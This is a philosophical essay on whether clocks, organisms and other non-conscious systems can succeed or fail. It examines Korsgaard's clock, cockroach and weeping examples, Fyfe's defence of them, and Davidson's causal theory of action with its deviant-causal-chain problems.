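# Success, failure and goals in machines and other non-conscious systems

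## What it means for a movement to succeed or fail

A movement can succeed or fail when it must produce a particular result to count as successful. A hand that reaches for a glass succeeds if it closes on the glass and fails if it knocks the glass over. People talk the same way about things without minds, saying that an alarm clock has failed if it stays silent at the set time, or that a pump has failed if it moves no water. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take such talk. Some think a mindless thing can fail only by not doing what some person wanted from it. Others think the way its parts work together is enough to determine what counts as failure. The dispute belongs partly to the philosophy of action, which asks what makes a bodily movement something a person does, and partly to the philosophy of biology, which has to explain what it means for a heart to be "for" pumping blood.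 It also affects how seriously to take the claim that a machine, such as a thermostat or a trained AI model, has a goal.

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary American philosopher in the tradition of Kant, takes the broader view. In her book *Self-Constitution*, she ascribes "intentional" movements to plants and clocks as well as to people and cockroaches. Calling a clock's movements intentional will sound mistaken to most readers, in large part because of the word "intentional" itself.

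### Two meanings of "intentional"

In everyday English, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a much wider sense, to mean being about something or directed at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. The belief that a shop is shut, the hope that it is open and a photograph of it are all about the shop. The belief is about the shop even if the believer did not form it on purpose. An intention to go there is one directed state among many, and differs from the rest in its role in bringing about action.

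The two meanings both come from the Latin word *intentio*. According to the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality in Ancient Philosophy* credits to a 1933 article by Herbert Spiegelberg, Latin writers before the high scholastic period used the word only in the practical sense of striving to do something. The modern debate about directedness starts with Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, are directed at something. If Brentano was right, a clock's chime can be directed at something only because a person uses it to convey what she has in mind, as she might use a sentence or a drawing.

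Korsgaard's usage matches neither meaning exactly. *Constructing Our Moral World* (Fyfe 2023), a dissertation that defends a version of Korsgaard's view, quotes her explanation that giving a movement intentional content means making it subject to "a standard of success and failure". In her example, a cockroach runs under the toaster to avoid the hand that would swat it, and we judge the run by that purpose. So a movement's *intentional content* is what it is directed at, whether or not anyone consciously intended it, and an *intentional movement*, in this broad sense, is one that has a success condition.

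Thoughts can be directed at things that don't exist. A reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, for example, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists. Movements can similarly be directed at outcomes that never come about, and failure depends on this. If a movement could be directed only at what actually followed from it, every movement would succeed.

### Success, truth and mere absence

A *success condition* is what must happen for a movement to count as having succeeded. A *truth condition* is how things must be for a belief or statement to be true. For example, the belief that the shop is shut is true if the shop is shut. Either condition can go unmet, but they differ in what has gone wrong when that happens. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man buys what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The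 two lists may end up the same. But if the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective has to correct his list. If the man's own list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the list is fine and he has made a mistake in his shopping. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", because the detective's list has to match what the man buys, while the man has to make his purchases match his list.

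Machines show the same contrast. A fuel gauge that reads half full when the tank is empty gives a false reading. A fuel pump that delivers nothing has failed, and there is no falsehood anywhere in it. (The gauge has failed as well, since its job is to track the fuel. Falsehood can be a way of failing, but it is only one way.)

Failing also differs from merely not happening. A toaster is as silent at eight as the broken alarm clock, but nobody thinks the toaster has failed. Korsgaard gives the example of a rock that rolls downhill, hits an obstacle and stops halfway. The rock did not reach the bottom, but it has not failed. If the cockroach does not make it under the toaster, it has failed, because its run, unlike the rock's roll, had a standard that called for getting there.

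*The Error Condition*, Fix's paper about what it takes for a principle to govern action, separates principles that describe from principles that set a norm. If fruit falls faster than a formulation of the law of gravity predicts, that formulation is false. A motorist who drives on the left in the United States breaks the traffic law, but the law still holds. Failure needs a standard of this second kind, which still applies to the cases that depart from it. "Alarm clocks of this model ring at the set time" could be either kind of principle. A clock that stays silent at the set time shows the statement to be false if it is only a generalisation about what the clocks do, but if it says what they are supposed to do, it remains correct and the clock is at fault.

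Fix adds a test that divides potentialities into capacities, which can be exercised well or badly, and vulnerabilities, which cannot. Walking is a capacity because a person can walk well or badly. Exploding is a vulnerability because a bomb could make anyone explode, but nobody explodes well or badly. On his account, a failed exercise of a capacity is an imperfect case of the same activity, so someone who gets a sum wrong has added badly rather than done a different thing called "deviating". That seems right of the cockroach too, which failed to reach the toaster rather than succeeded at stopping short of it. Fix, however, holds that only organisms have capacities. A clock can apparently keep time well or badly, so someone who thinks clocks have capacities will ask why that does not count.

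A movement can succeed or fail even if it has no purpose beyond itself. In a note that Fyfe quotes, Korsgaard gives the example of someone who dances for the sheer joy of it, who can still fail by falling flat on his face.

### The basic terms

Five words need fixed meanings, because writers in different fields use them differently.

- A movement is any change in a thing or its parts, whatever brings it about. A door swings shut in the wind.
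- An action is a movement that belongs to an agent as its own doing. A student raises her hand to ask a question.
- A function is what a part, a movement or a whole thing is for. A kettle is for boiling water.
- A malfunction is a failure to do what a thing is for, while it is still for that. A kettle with a burnt-out element is still for boiling water, and cannot.
- A teleologically organised system (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) is a thing whose parts and movements work together so that the whole does something. The pedals, chain and wheels of a bicycle together carry the rider along.

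The last clause in the definition of malfunction matters. If someone cuts the bottom out of an old kettle and hangs it up as a lampshade, it is not a malfunctioning kettle, or at least the case for calling it one is much weaker.

"Action" is the most contested of the five. Harry Frankfurt, whom *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* quotes, described the problem of action as explaining the contrast between what an agent does and "what merely happens to him". The usual way to draw this contrast appeals to intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard theory, it explains, an agent's actions are intentional because the agent's own mental states and events cause them. It also notes that beings incapable of intentional action still seem to show genuine agency. Whether a movement is an action may therefore be a separate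 question from whether it can fail.

### Four questions

We naturally say that a mousetrap failed when it snaps shut on nothing, and this can mean four different things.

The first test is whether the movement has a success condition at all. It is hard to deny that a mousetrap's snap has one, since the snap is for catching a mouse and can close on air instead. It is hard to say the same of a rock rolling down a hillside. A movement can pass this test while every other question about it remains open.

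The second claim concerns what determines the condition. Fix uses an arithmetic example to show why this question needs an answer. Someone who takes 36 and 18 and arrives at 2 has made a mistake if she was adding, but is right if she was dividing. Something other than the result has to determine which she was doing before anyone can mark her answer, and the same is true of a pocket calculator that displays a 2. Two rival answers dominate the debate.

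The first answer is the causal theory of action, associated above all with Donald Davidson. It holds that a movement has its purpose because a suitable mental state, such as an intention, or a belief together with a desire, caused it in the right way. If the thing that moves has no mind, a defender of this theory has to find the mental state in a maker or a user.

Korsgaard and Fyfe give the second answer, that a movement has its purpose because of its place in a teleologically organised system. No thought needs to accompany the movement, so the movements of a thing without a mind can have a purpose.

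A third question is whose success or failure it is. When a mousetrap's snap fails, the householder may have forgotten the bait, the factory may have fitted a weak spring, or the trap may have been sound and the mouse quick. Saying that the snap failed does not settle whether the failure belongs to the trap or to one of the people behind it. Korsgaard, in another passage that Fyfe quotes, is willing to regard lungs, car engines and alarm clocks as capable of success and failure, insofar as they have "some sort of job to do". Fyfe is more guarded: he does not accept that artefacts can make intentional movements by themselves, and he counts plants and mice as agents but not mousetraps or carburettors. The question can also trouble accounts of human beings. If a belief and a desire inside a woman cause her arm to go up, it is fair to ask what part she plays, and some critics of the causal theory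 think its defenders have overlooked her.

Finally, systems differ in whether they represent their ends. A system represents its end if it has some inner state that stands for the outcome, as a traveller may picture the station. The spring and bar of a mousetrap contain nothing that stands for a mouse. Korsgaard places living things on a continuum in this respect. Plants are at the bottom, since their movements have a purpose but are not guided by perception. Simple animals, whose movements are guided by perception, are next. Above them are intelligent animals, which have some idea of what they are trying to do, and then human beings, who can also reflect on it.

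In *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, Kohler reads Korsgaard as drawing an important line between plants and animals. On this reading, a bat chasing an insect performs an action because its perception of the insect as food guides its movement. Plants and artefacts have teleological organisation, but no representation guides their movements. Kohler reserves the word "intentional" for movements guided by a representation, so in his summary a clock makes no intentional movements, whereas in the passages that Fyfe quotes it does. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns whether a representation guides the movement and the second concerns whether the movement has a success condition. Kohler doubts that the line should decide what counts as action. He follows the philosopher Tyler Burge in extending the word "action" to some movements that no perception guides,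 which Burge calls "primitive agency".

Keeping the four apart prevents some hasty inferences from one to another. A seedling that bends towards a window may have a success condition without representing the light. A railway timetable represents the arrival of the 9.10 but does nothing to bring it about.

### Having a goal and feeling something

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on reaching some outcome, though researchers define and measure it in several ways. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds another route to its charging dock when a chair is in the way is more goal-directed than a wind-up toy that keeps running into the chair. Goal-directedness is distinct from *consciousness*, which means feeling or experiencing something.

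Suppose the robot keeps a map of the flat with the dock marked on it, and one evening it gets stuck under the sofa with an empty battery. Even if we answer yes to all four questions, and grant that the trip had a success condition, that the organisation of the robot's own parts fixed it, that the failure was the robot's own, and that the map represented the dock, it does not follow that the robot felt anything as the battery ran down. Fyfe relies on the same point when he says that movements capable of success and failure are not unique to conscious agents. The reverse inference fails too. Someone dozing in a warm bath feels a good deal and pursues nothing, and many philosophers hold that an itch is a conscious state that is not about anything.

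People usually feel disappointed or ashamed when they fail, which may be why saying that a machine has failed can sound like a claim about its inner life. A follower of Brentano will object at an earlier step, arguing that the robot's map can represent the dock only if there is a mind behind it. Even if that is so, the mind could be the programmer's. If it were the robot's own, we could conclude that the robot is conscious only by also assuming that every mental state is conscious.

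## Korsgaard's argument from weeping, clocks and alarms

Korsgaard argues that a clock can fail, relying mainly on five examples: a rolling rock, a running cockroach, a clock that strikes the wrong hour, an alarm that never rings, and a person in tears. The first four appear in sections 5.4.4 and 5.4.5 of *Self-Constitution* (2009), and the last in section 5.5.3.

1. A movement has intentional content, in the sense that matters for action, if it is subject to a standard of success and failure.
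2. A rock that stops halfway down a hill has not failed, but a cockroach that does not make it under the toaster has. So the cockroach's run has intentional content and the rock's roll has none.
3. A clock fails if it strikes eleven at twelve, or if its alarm stays silent at the set time, although no thought accompanies anything a clock does.
4. So a movement can have intentional content without any thought accompanying it.
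5. A clock's movements have their content because the clock is organised so as to tell the time.
6. When a person weeps, a mental state causes the weeping and makes sense of it, yet weeping normally cannot fail.
7. So a mental state can cause a movement, and make sense of it, without giving it a success condition.
8. A movement therefore gets its success condition from its place in a teleologically organised system, and not from a mental cause.

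Most of this stays close to Korsgaard's words as Fyfe quotes them. The general conclusion in step 8 is Fyfe's wording, though he credits her with the view, and it goes further than the examples support. The clock example shows at most that organisation can supply a success condition. Someone could accept that and still think that intentions also supply one in creatures that have them.

### The rock, the cockroach and the clock

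The rock and the cockroach are useful to compare because they are so alike. Each moves towards a place and stops short of it. The rock "is rolling down the hill" and the cockroach "is running under the toaster", so even the sentences have the same form. Korsgaard first describes the cockroach as running under the toaster to avoid a swat, just as a spider crawls to the centre of its web to eat the moth there. She then drops the purpose from the description and points out that the cockroach can still fail. The standard must therefore come from something about the cockroach, not from our adding "in order to" to the sentence.

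(The cockroach in fact has at least two standards to meet. It could reach the toaster and get swatted anyway, or stop short and survive because the hand missed. "It failed" is always short for "it failed at something".)

Comparing the cockroach with the rock doesn't show which feature of the cockroach makes the difference. A cockroach is alive, perceives the hand, has a nervous system, and has parts that work together. A rock has none of these features, so any of them could be the source of the standard. The clock narrows the possibilities, because it has no life, nerves or perception, yet we say it has failed when it goes wrong. Like the cockroach, it does have parts that work together to do something.

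In Korsgaard's first clock example, both hands point to twelve and the clock strikes eleven times. An observer who doesn't know the right time and has never met the clockmaker can tell that something has gone wrong, because the hands and the bell indicate different times. The clock has failed whether the hands or the bell is wrong, though she cannot tell which. If it is really eleven o'clock, for example, the bell is right and the hands are an hour fast.

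The silent alarm is an odder case because nothing moves in it. The clock has still failed, since it should have rung and did not, so movements can't be the only things that succeed or fail. The standard seems to apply first to the whole clock, and to its movements only because they are how the clock does what it does. This fits Korsgaard's explanation, which appeals to how the clock is put together rather than to anything about a particular ring. It also explains why the toaster's silence at eight is not a failure.

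An alarm clock's mechanism determines that it should ring at the set time, but a sleeper has to set it to eight. Part of the success condition therefore comes from her, which is one reason to suspect that the clock's purposes come only from the people who use it.

### Weeping

In the clock examples, a movement can fail with no thought behind it. Korsgaard uses weeping for the reverse case. A woman might weep because she is hurt, or because she has just heard that a rival she believed dead has survived an accident. In both cases her state of mind makes sense of the tears as well as causing them, whereas chopping an onion only causes them. We can even reproach her for the tears over the rival, though not for onion tears, because they show what she feels about him. Fyfe, who summarises these examples, says that such tears inherit "something like intentionality" from the state of mind behind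 them.

But it is hard to say what failing at weeping would be. The cockroach running to get under the toaster fails if it doesn't get there, whereas a woman weeping at bad news doesn't have to achieve anything for her weeping to succeed. Korsgaard allows one exception, weeping on purpose. An actor who has to cry in the last act can try and fail, and if he succeeds, she says, his weeping is to that extent an action.

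Put side by side, the examples look like this.

| Movement | Does a state of mind cause it and make sense of it? | Can it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| A rock rolls downhill | No | No |
| A clock strikes the hour | No, or at least not one of the clock's own | Yes |
| A woman weeps at bad news | Yes | Normally not |
| An actor tries to weep on stage | Yes | Yes |

The two columns would agree in every row if success conditions always came from states of mind and states of mind always produced success conditions. They agree for the rock and the actor, but not for the clock, which has success conditions without a state of mind, or the weeping woman, for whom the reverse is true.

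Korsgaard needs both the weeping and the clock to separate what caused a movement from what would count as its success. Weeping has a mental cause but no success condition, while the clock's movement has a success condition but no mental cause. If she had only the clock, an opponent could grant that clocks are special and still insist that every movement with a mental cause has a success condition. If she had only the weeping, an opponent could say that only mental causes supply success conditions, though not all of them do.

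### How a thing does what it does

The argument depends on the idea that a clock is organised so as to tell the time. In *Aristotle's Function Argument*, Korsgaard (2008) argues that a thing's "function", as Aristotle uses the word, is its way of functioning, or "how a thing does what it does", rather than its purpose. Her idea of the clock's organisation therefore differs from the natural reading, which is that the clock is for telling the time because somebody wanted to know it. The paper's subject is human beings, whose way of doing things, she says, is to make rational choices.

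A pendulum clock and a sundial serve the same purpose but function differently. In the clock, a falling weight drives a set of wheels, a swinging pendulum lets them turn at a steady rate, and the hands show how far they have turned. The sundial has a rod that casts a shadow. Someone who knew only that both were for telling the time would not know what could go wrong with either. For example, only the clock can run slow because its pendulum is too long.

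*Teleology and Normativity* (Silverstein 2016) gives a similar account of Korsgaard's view. On this reading, a thing's function lies in its "internal teleological organization" and is not given to it from outside by a designer. A house, for example, is a house because its parts fit together so that it can serve as a habitable shelter. The same organisation is the standard for judging it. If someone asks why a house ought to keep the rain out, the only answer is that this is what houses do, and anyone who still wants a reason has not understood what a house is.

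This helps explain why Korsgaard groups organs with machines. In *The Normative Constitution of Agency* (2014), she says that lungs, kidneys, the heart, car engines and alarm clocks all have a job to do. The heart is a useful example for her because nobody has to intend a heartbeat and, on a Darwinian view, nobody designed the heart. If a heart can fail in the same sense as an alarm clock, failure does not require a designer. But she says, cautiously, that "we regard" these things as capable of success and failure insofar as we regard them as having a job. A sceptic could accept this and conclude that the job exists only in our way of looking at them, for hearts as well as clocks.

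Silverstein thinks the whole approach has a serious flaw. If being organised to shelter people is both what makes something a house and what makes it a good house, then a thing that cannot shelter anyone is not a house at all, so it cannot be a bad one. He points out that Aristotle accepted this result, at least for eyes, when he said that an eye that cannot see is an eye in name only. But then nothing can be thoroughly defective, because anything that completely failed to meet the standard would no longer be the kind of thing the standard applies to.

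Korsgaard replies that belonging to a kind comes in degrees. Silverstein objects that, on this view, the worse a house is, the less of a house it is, and so the less the standard for houses applies to it. He is mainly criticizing her theory of action, on which a bad action is less of an action, but he thinks the problem also applies to houses and axes.

The objection also applies to clocks, though not to all of them equally. It doesn't affect a clock that strikes eleven at twelve. The wheels turn, the hands go round and it strikes every hour, so it is plainly a clock, and one of the things it does has gone wrong. Nor does the objection affect an alarm clock that rings every day except one. But a clock whose works have rusted solid tells no time at all, and if the standard comes only from how it now works, there is no standard for it to fail. Yet we would ordinarily say that this clock has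 failed most completely. Silverstein suggests saying that a house is *for* sheltering people, whether or not it can, and letting something outside it, such as the builder's intentions, help settle what it is for. This would allow us to say that the rusted clock has failed, but it would also reintroduce the appeal to a mind that Korsgaard had tried to avoid.

A clock can also strike the wrong hour when none of its parts is broken. In some older striking clocks, a separate wheel counts the strokes independently of the hands. If somebody pushes the hands forward without letting the clock strike, the bell can sound eleven when the hands show twelve, which is Korsgaard's example. Each wheel still does just what its shape makes it do, so we could not learn from a complete description of the wheels alone that twelve strokes were due. We also have to know that the wheels are there *so as to* tell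 the time. It is not obvious that facts about the wheels alone can establish that purpose, and theories of function try to explain what does establish it.

### From plants to people

Korsgaard does not think that a clock acts. Her reason is based on her continuum from plants to human beings (section 5.4.7). Every movement on the continuum has a success condition, but how much the moving thing guides its own movement changes along it.

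Perception guides an animal's movements but not a plant's. As Kohler explains Korsgaard's view, a response is built into an animal's perceptions. A hawk sees a vole as prey, and its instincts tie seeing prey to giving chase, without the hawk first working out that the small brown shape is a vole and then deciding to be interested. Korsgaard calls this response "primitively normative" because the hawk sees the vole as something to go after, although it knows nothing about norms.

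Kohler also explains why instinct matters so much to Korsgaard's argument. Korsgaard wants the hawk itself to be the source of the chase. If the sight of the vole simply triggered the hawk's wings, the source would be the perception instead. She answers that the sight moves the hawk only through its instincts, which belong to its nature as a hawk and do for it what a will does for a person.

Intelligent animals can also learn, which lets them make connections that instinct did not supply. An animal that needs to hide can choose between two hiding places, but it cannot choose the end that makes a hiding place worth choosing. It acts on a principle that its nature gives it, whereas a person can choose the principle she acts on. In grave danger, she can notice the urge to run and decide that it is not a good enough reason to run.

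A clock has the organisation but lacks this guidance. It strikes twelve because of how its wheels fit together, and it perceives nothing, so on this measure it belongs with the plants at the bottom of the continuum. Its movements can be intentional, in Korsgaard's broad sense, without being actions, because an action must be the agent's own doing as well as have a success condition.

The second requirement is a large part of her theory. Berdini's thesis on Korsgaard's account of agency calls it an "authorship view", one that says how an agent's psychology must be organised for an action to be genuinely hers. A clock has no psychology. According to Korsgaard's 2014 chapter, saying that someone acted implies that the movement came from her own activity and that we may fairly treat it as an expression of who she is. You might fairly think less of a friend who forgets to wake you, whereas you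 would just replace an alarm clock that fails to ring.

Organisation and guidance may not be as easy to separate as this suggests. Kohler reports that, for Korsgaard, an animal is autonomous when it is governed by principles that its own teleological form gives it. A clock is also governed by its form, so her reason for denying that clocks act must be that they perceive nothing, not that something foreign controls them. That reason is harder to defend for a machine with sensors than for a grandfather clock.

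### What Fyfe adds

Korsgaard's examples are easy to confuse with Fyfe's use of them, because he presents most of his argument as hers. He objects that the causal theory of action counts some movements as actions when they are not, and that it leaves out some intentional movements that things without minds can make.

Fyfe supports the first charge with his own example. A man wants to tell a woman that he is smitten with her, but he thinks it would be inappropriate, so he decides not to, or at least hasn't made up his mind. His desire makes him blush, and the blush reveals his feelings to her, as he desired. Fyfe argues that the causal theory therefore implies that the blush is an intentional action. But it obviously isn't, since nobody succeeds or fails at blushing.

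Fyfe treats this as a version of the problem of deviant causal chains, in which the right mental state leads to the right result by the wrong route. He notes that Korsgaard does not discuss weeping under that heading, and the two examples are rather different. The man's blush achieves something he wanted, while the woman's tears need not. She weeps in the ordinary way, from grief or disappointment, so her example involves no strange route from mind to movement.

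Weeping is a weaker objection to the causal theory than it might seem, because a causal theorist does not claim that every mental cause produces an action. The cause has to be an intention, or a belief paired with a desire, and grief is neither. A causal theorist can therefore agree with Korsgaard that weeping at bad news is not an action and, for much the same reason, that the woman is not trying to do anything. The example does refute the cruder idea that a movement has a success condition whenever a meaningful state of mind causes it.

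The blushing case is more relevant to the causal theory, but Fyfe's description of it changes. At first, the man has a desire that he has decided not to act on or is still weighing. Later, Fyfe says that the man's "intention to tell" caused the blush. If the man decided not to tell her, he had no such intention, and a causal theorist can say that the right kind of cause was missing.

For the second charge, Fyfe quotes Korsgaard's clock passage. But he denies that artefacts make such movements by themselves, so his case has to rest on plants. Korsgaard also claims less than he needs, since she writes that we need not suppose any thought "accompanies" the movement. No thought accompanies the striking of a clock at midnight in an empty house, but a clockmaker's thoughts may still be among the reasons it strikes. To show that no mind is needed at all, one would also have to rule out a role for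 the clockmaker's thoughts.

Korsgaard's own attitude to mental causes also seems milder than his. Her 2014 chapter contrasts a "naturalistic" conception of agency, on which someone is an agent when certain mental states of his cause his movements, with a "normative" one, on which he makes himself an agent by following certain principles. She argues that we need both conceptions to explain why an action is a person's own activity and also an expression of who he is. The principles unify him, so that he, and not merely some state inside him, can count as the cause of what he does. She therefore criticises theories that explain agency by mental causes alone, but she still gives mental causes a role.

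### Can crying fail?

The claim that weeping cannot normally fail is probably the weakest step in the argument. When a hungry newborn cries at night, a parent usually hears and feeds her. It is very plausible that this is what the crying is for, since crying is almost the only thing she can do about her hunger. If both parents are wearing earplugs and nobody comes, the crying seems to have failed, for the same reason that an alarm has failed if it rings and the sleeper doesn't wake.

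Korsgaard's own account makes it hard to deny that a baby's crying can succeed or fail. She holds that a movement can have a success condition without any accompanying thought, as long as it plays a part in something suitably organised. A baby is at least as well organised as a clock, and her crying helps keep her alive. If the clock's bell has a success condition, so does the cry. Korsgaard asked what would count as failing, and a hungry baby's crying fails if nobody comes.

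This does not affect the clock example, so Korsgaard can still say that a movement may have a success condition without a thought behind it. But she may lose weeping as her example of a movement that a state of mind causes and makes sense of without giving it a success condition. She could instead use the example of a man who hears terrible news and drops his cup. The shock caused him to drop it, and we understand why he did, but dropping the cup serves no purpose. This example is less satisfying than weeping, since dropping a cup does not express shock in quite the way that weeping expresses grief. Fyfe's blush would be a riskier substitute, because if blushing serves to show others that one is embarrassed, it has the same problem as weeping.

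Korsgaard could instead limit her claim to adults. A woman who weeps alone in a parked car is not calling anyone. Her weeping may no longer have the function that crying had when she was a baby, or it may still have that function, like an alarm ringing in an empty house. The answer depends on whether a movement keeps a function because of its history or has one only because of what it does now, and theories of function disagree about that.

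A third way to defend the argument is to rely on Korsgaard's exact words. She says that when we describe someone as weeping, we don't bring in the possibility of failure, as we do when we say that the cockroach is running under the toaster. That is true, but the descriptions aren't well matched, because "running under the toaster" mentions a destination and "weeping" doesn't mention any goal. If we say only that the cockroach is running, we don't bring in failure either. If we say that the baby is crying for her mother, we do. So a movement may have a purpose even when our description leaves it out.

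The most promising reply accepts that crying has a success condition but denies that the failure is the baby's. When someone's kidneys stop working, we say that her kidneys have failed, not that she has failed at filtering her blood. Korsgaard's list of things with a job includes kidneys, so she already allows that a part of a person can fail at its own job. She could say that crying is the job of a signalling system in the baby's body, and that this system fails when nobody comes. The baby hasn't failed at anything, because she wasn't trying to do anything. Similarly, if a grown woman's tears have a function, it could belong to her body, in which case nobody could say that she wept unsuccessfully.

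This seems to meet the objection, but Korsgaard must then weaken her claim. She can say only that weeping has no success condition belonging to the person who weeps, not that it has none at all. The contrast between weeping and the cockroach's run is then about whose failure it is, rather than whether the movement can fail.

Korsgaard also needs to explain why the run counts as the cockroach's own action. An opponent could say that the cockroach's escape system failed, and that the cockroach itself was no more trying to do anything than the baby was. Her continuum suggests that the two cases differ because the cockroach's perception of the hand guides its run, whereas hunger makes a newborn cry whether or not it perceives anyone who might help.

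That answer works less well as the child grows. A toddler left in her cot may cry, stop to listen for footsteps, and cry louder when she hears none. What she hears guides her crying, much as the sight of the hand guides the cockroach. If nobody comes, the failure is hard to attribute to a system in her body, because she herself was trying to get someone to come.

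## Whether purpose must come from a mental cause

Anyone who thinks that purposes always come from minds has to explain how a mind gives a movement its purpose. The best-known explanation is the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson set out in 1963. Most philosophers of action then thought that a person's reasons could not be causes. Suppose Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many of Davidson's contemporaries denied that Gilbert's decision caused him to kneel. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus, and philosophers now often treat the causal view as obvious.

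### Having a reason and acting on it

On Davidson's account, a reason for acting consists of a "pro attitude" and a belief that the action will serve that attitude. "Pro attitude" is his broad term for wanting something, valuing it or feeling bound to do it. A cook who adds sage to a stew may want to improve the taste and believe that sage will do so. That desire and belief explain what she saw in adding the sage.

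But she could have that want and that belief, and the sage could go in, without her adding it for that reason. Perhaps somebody jogged her hand while she was holding the jar. Her reason would have justified adding the sage, but it doesn't explain why the sage is in the stew. Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action.

The argument is stronger when someone has two reasons. In another of Davidson's examples, a man poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain but also wanting him out of the way. The poisoner could be wrong about which motive made him do it, and such a mistake is possible if reasons are causes. But if reasons only made sense of actions, it is hard to see what he could be wrong about, because both motives make sense of the poisoning.

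A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, thought we could explain an action by looking at its context. A driver nears a turn, knows that he ought to signal, and raises his arm, so we understand that he is signalling. Davidson replied that this leaves out why the driver raised his arm. A driver who knew he was nearing a turn and ought to signal could still be waving to a friend.

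Other opponents objected that causes require laws, and that no law tells us what people with a given desire will do. Davidson answered that we can know what caused something without knowing a law that would have predicted it. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows why the window broke, even if she doesn't know how hard a blow that kind of glass can take.

Davidson said that the best argument for his causal theory of action was the lack of a satisfactory alternative, and he did not claim to have proved that only causes could explain why someone acts for a reason. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* disputes that alternatives are lacking. It argues that to explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another, a causal theorist has to say that some reasons move us more strongly than others, and that an opponent of the causal theory can say this too. If so, Davidson showed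 that every theory of action must account for the "because" in "she did it because she wanted to", but not that causation is the only way to account for it.

The causal theory also gives a neat account of success and failure. Davidson describes a man who boards a plane marked "London", intending to fly to London, England. The plane is going to London, Ontario. Nothing went wrong with his walk down the aisle, yet he has failed, because of what he had in mind. Another passenger with the same sort of body could make the same movements and succeed, if Ontario was where she wanted to go. It is hard to see how the way their bodies work could account for the difference. (Korsgaard could reply that a person's thoughts are part of how she is organised, but then thoughts are supplying the standard after all.)

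### The climber who lets go

In 1973, Davidson published a counterexample to the simple version of his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. They caused him to let go, and they could have been his reason for letting go, but he never chose to do it and did not do it intentionally.

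This is a deviant causal chain, like the one Fyfe sees in the case of the blushing man. The right result came about by the wrong process. It doesn't help to require that the climber also wanted to loosen his hold at that moment, because that desire could have unnerved him in the same way.

Some deviant chains go wrong outside the body. In an example Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample and kill the intended victim. David Armstrong suggested that for a killing like this to be intentional, events must roughly follow the route the agent had reasoned out. The gunman planned for the bullet to kill his victim, so this condition rules out the case. Davidson thought this sort of case might be soluble. The climber seemed to him much harder, because the chain goes wrong between the climber's mind and his hand.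 To rule that out, we would have to say how beliefs and desires must work on the body when someone acts on them, and Davidson despaired of doing so.

He still held that someone acts with a certain intention if the right attitudes cause the movement "in the right way". He admitted that this was incomplete, and that in 1963 he had expected to be able to give a non-circular account of the right way.

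### Two repairs

One repair is to require that the movement be sensitive to the content of the intention. In 1989 John Bishop proposed testing whether the agent would have done something different if she had intended to do it. A climber who deliberately lowers his companion passes, because he would have gone more slowly or stopped halfway if he had meant to. The unnerved climber does badly, because his hand would have slipped just the same if he had been planning to let go on the count of three.

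This explains much of what is wrong in the climber's case, but a movement can closely track an intention and still not be the agent's doing. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley imagines that you intend to kick your leg while a doctor is examining you. The doctor can read minds and wants to fulfil your intention, so he taps your knee, making your leg kick. We can add that he would have tapped the other knee if you had intended to kick with the other leg. Your intention then determines which leg moves, but the doctor is in control.

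The other repair is to require guidance throughout the movement. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that what matters is whether the agent guides a movement while it happens, not what set it off. Someone reaching for a glass adjusts her arm if the glass is further away than she thought, whereas the unnerved climber isn't guiding his fingers. A causal theorist can adopt this idea by requiring the intention to keep guiding the movement until it ends.

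Frankfurt thought this view missed cases in which an agent guides a movement without any mental state causing it. A driver coasting downhill may be so content with the car's speed and direction that he never touches the controls. Gravity alone moves the car, but he is still guiding it because he is ready to step in. Guidance may itself be too strict a requirement for action, however. Kelley points out that a frog shoots out its tongue at a fly without correcting its aim on the way, and it would be odd to deny for that reason that the frog did anything.

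Neither repair gives a complete definition. Fyfe quotes George Wilson's verdict that the failures point to "a global breakdown" of the causal project, and agrees that we should abandon it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, also recommends giving up on saving the project and building a theory of action on control instead. But the failure to define "the right way" is much better evidence against the definitions than against the idea that intentions cause actions. Kelley notes that deviant chains are a problem for all sorts of theories that appeal to explanation, and we don't usually conclude that such theories are entirely wrong.

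### The blush

The causal theorist replied that Fyfe's smitten man wanted to reveal his feelings but did not intend to. On Davidson's later account, to want something is to see it as good in some respect, whereas to intend it is to judge that it is the thing to do, given everything else one believes. Someone may want to go to London next week but not intend to, because the trip would interfere with things she wants more. The smitten man is in the same position if he wants to tell the woman but thinks it would be inappropriate. Even if he means to tell her some day, he does not intend to do it now, and Fyfe grants that the man does not intend to let her know at that moment by blushing.

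The blush doesn't fit Davidson's 1963 account either, since the man presumably has no belief about what blushing would achieve.

The example is harder for the causal theory if the man has resolved to tell her at once and knows that she can read his face. He takes a breath to speak, the resolution itself makes him blush, and she understands. This time he does intend to tell her now, and that intention has caused her to find out. He seems to have got what he wanted without succeeding in telling her, since the blush revealed it before he could speak. This is a real problem for the causal theory, but it is the same problem as the climber's. The same repairs apply, because he wasn't guiding the blush and couldn't have held it back if she had looked away.

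### The stopped clock

Fyfe, following Korsgaard, says that a movement gets its purpose from its place in a teleologically organised system. This view has a matching difficulty. The hands of a clock are there to show the time, and a stopped clock shows the right time twice a day. But the clock isn't working at those moments. It is right by luck, much as the climber is rid of his companion by luck.

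A defender of Fyfe might object that a stopped clock isn't moving, so there is no movement to assess. An alarm clock with a jammed hammer avoids this objection. If a passing lorry shakes the hammer free at eight o'clock, just when the alarm is due, the bell rings. The hammer's movement has its usual place in the clock and comes at the right time, but its success is due to the lorry.

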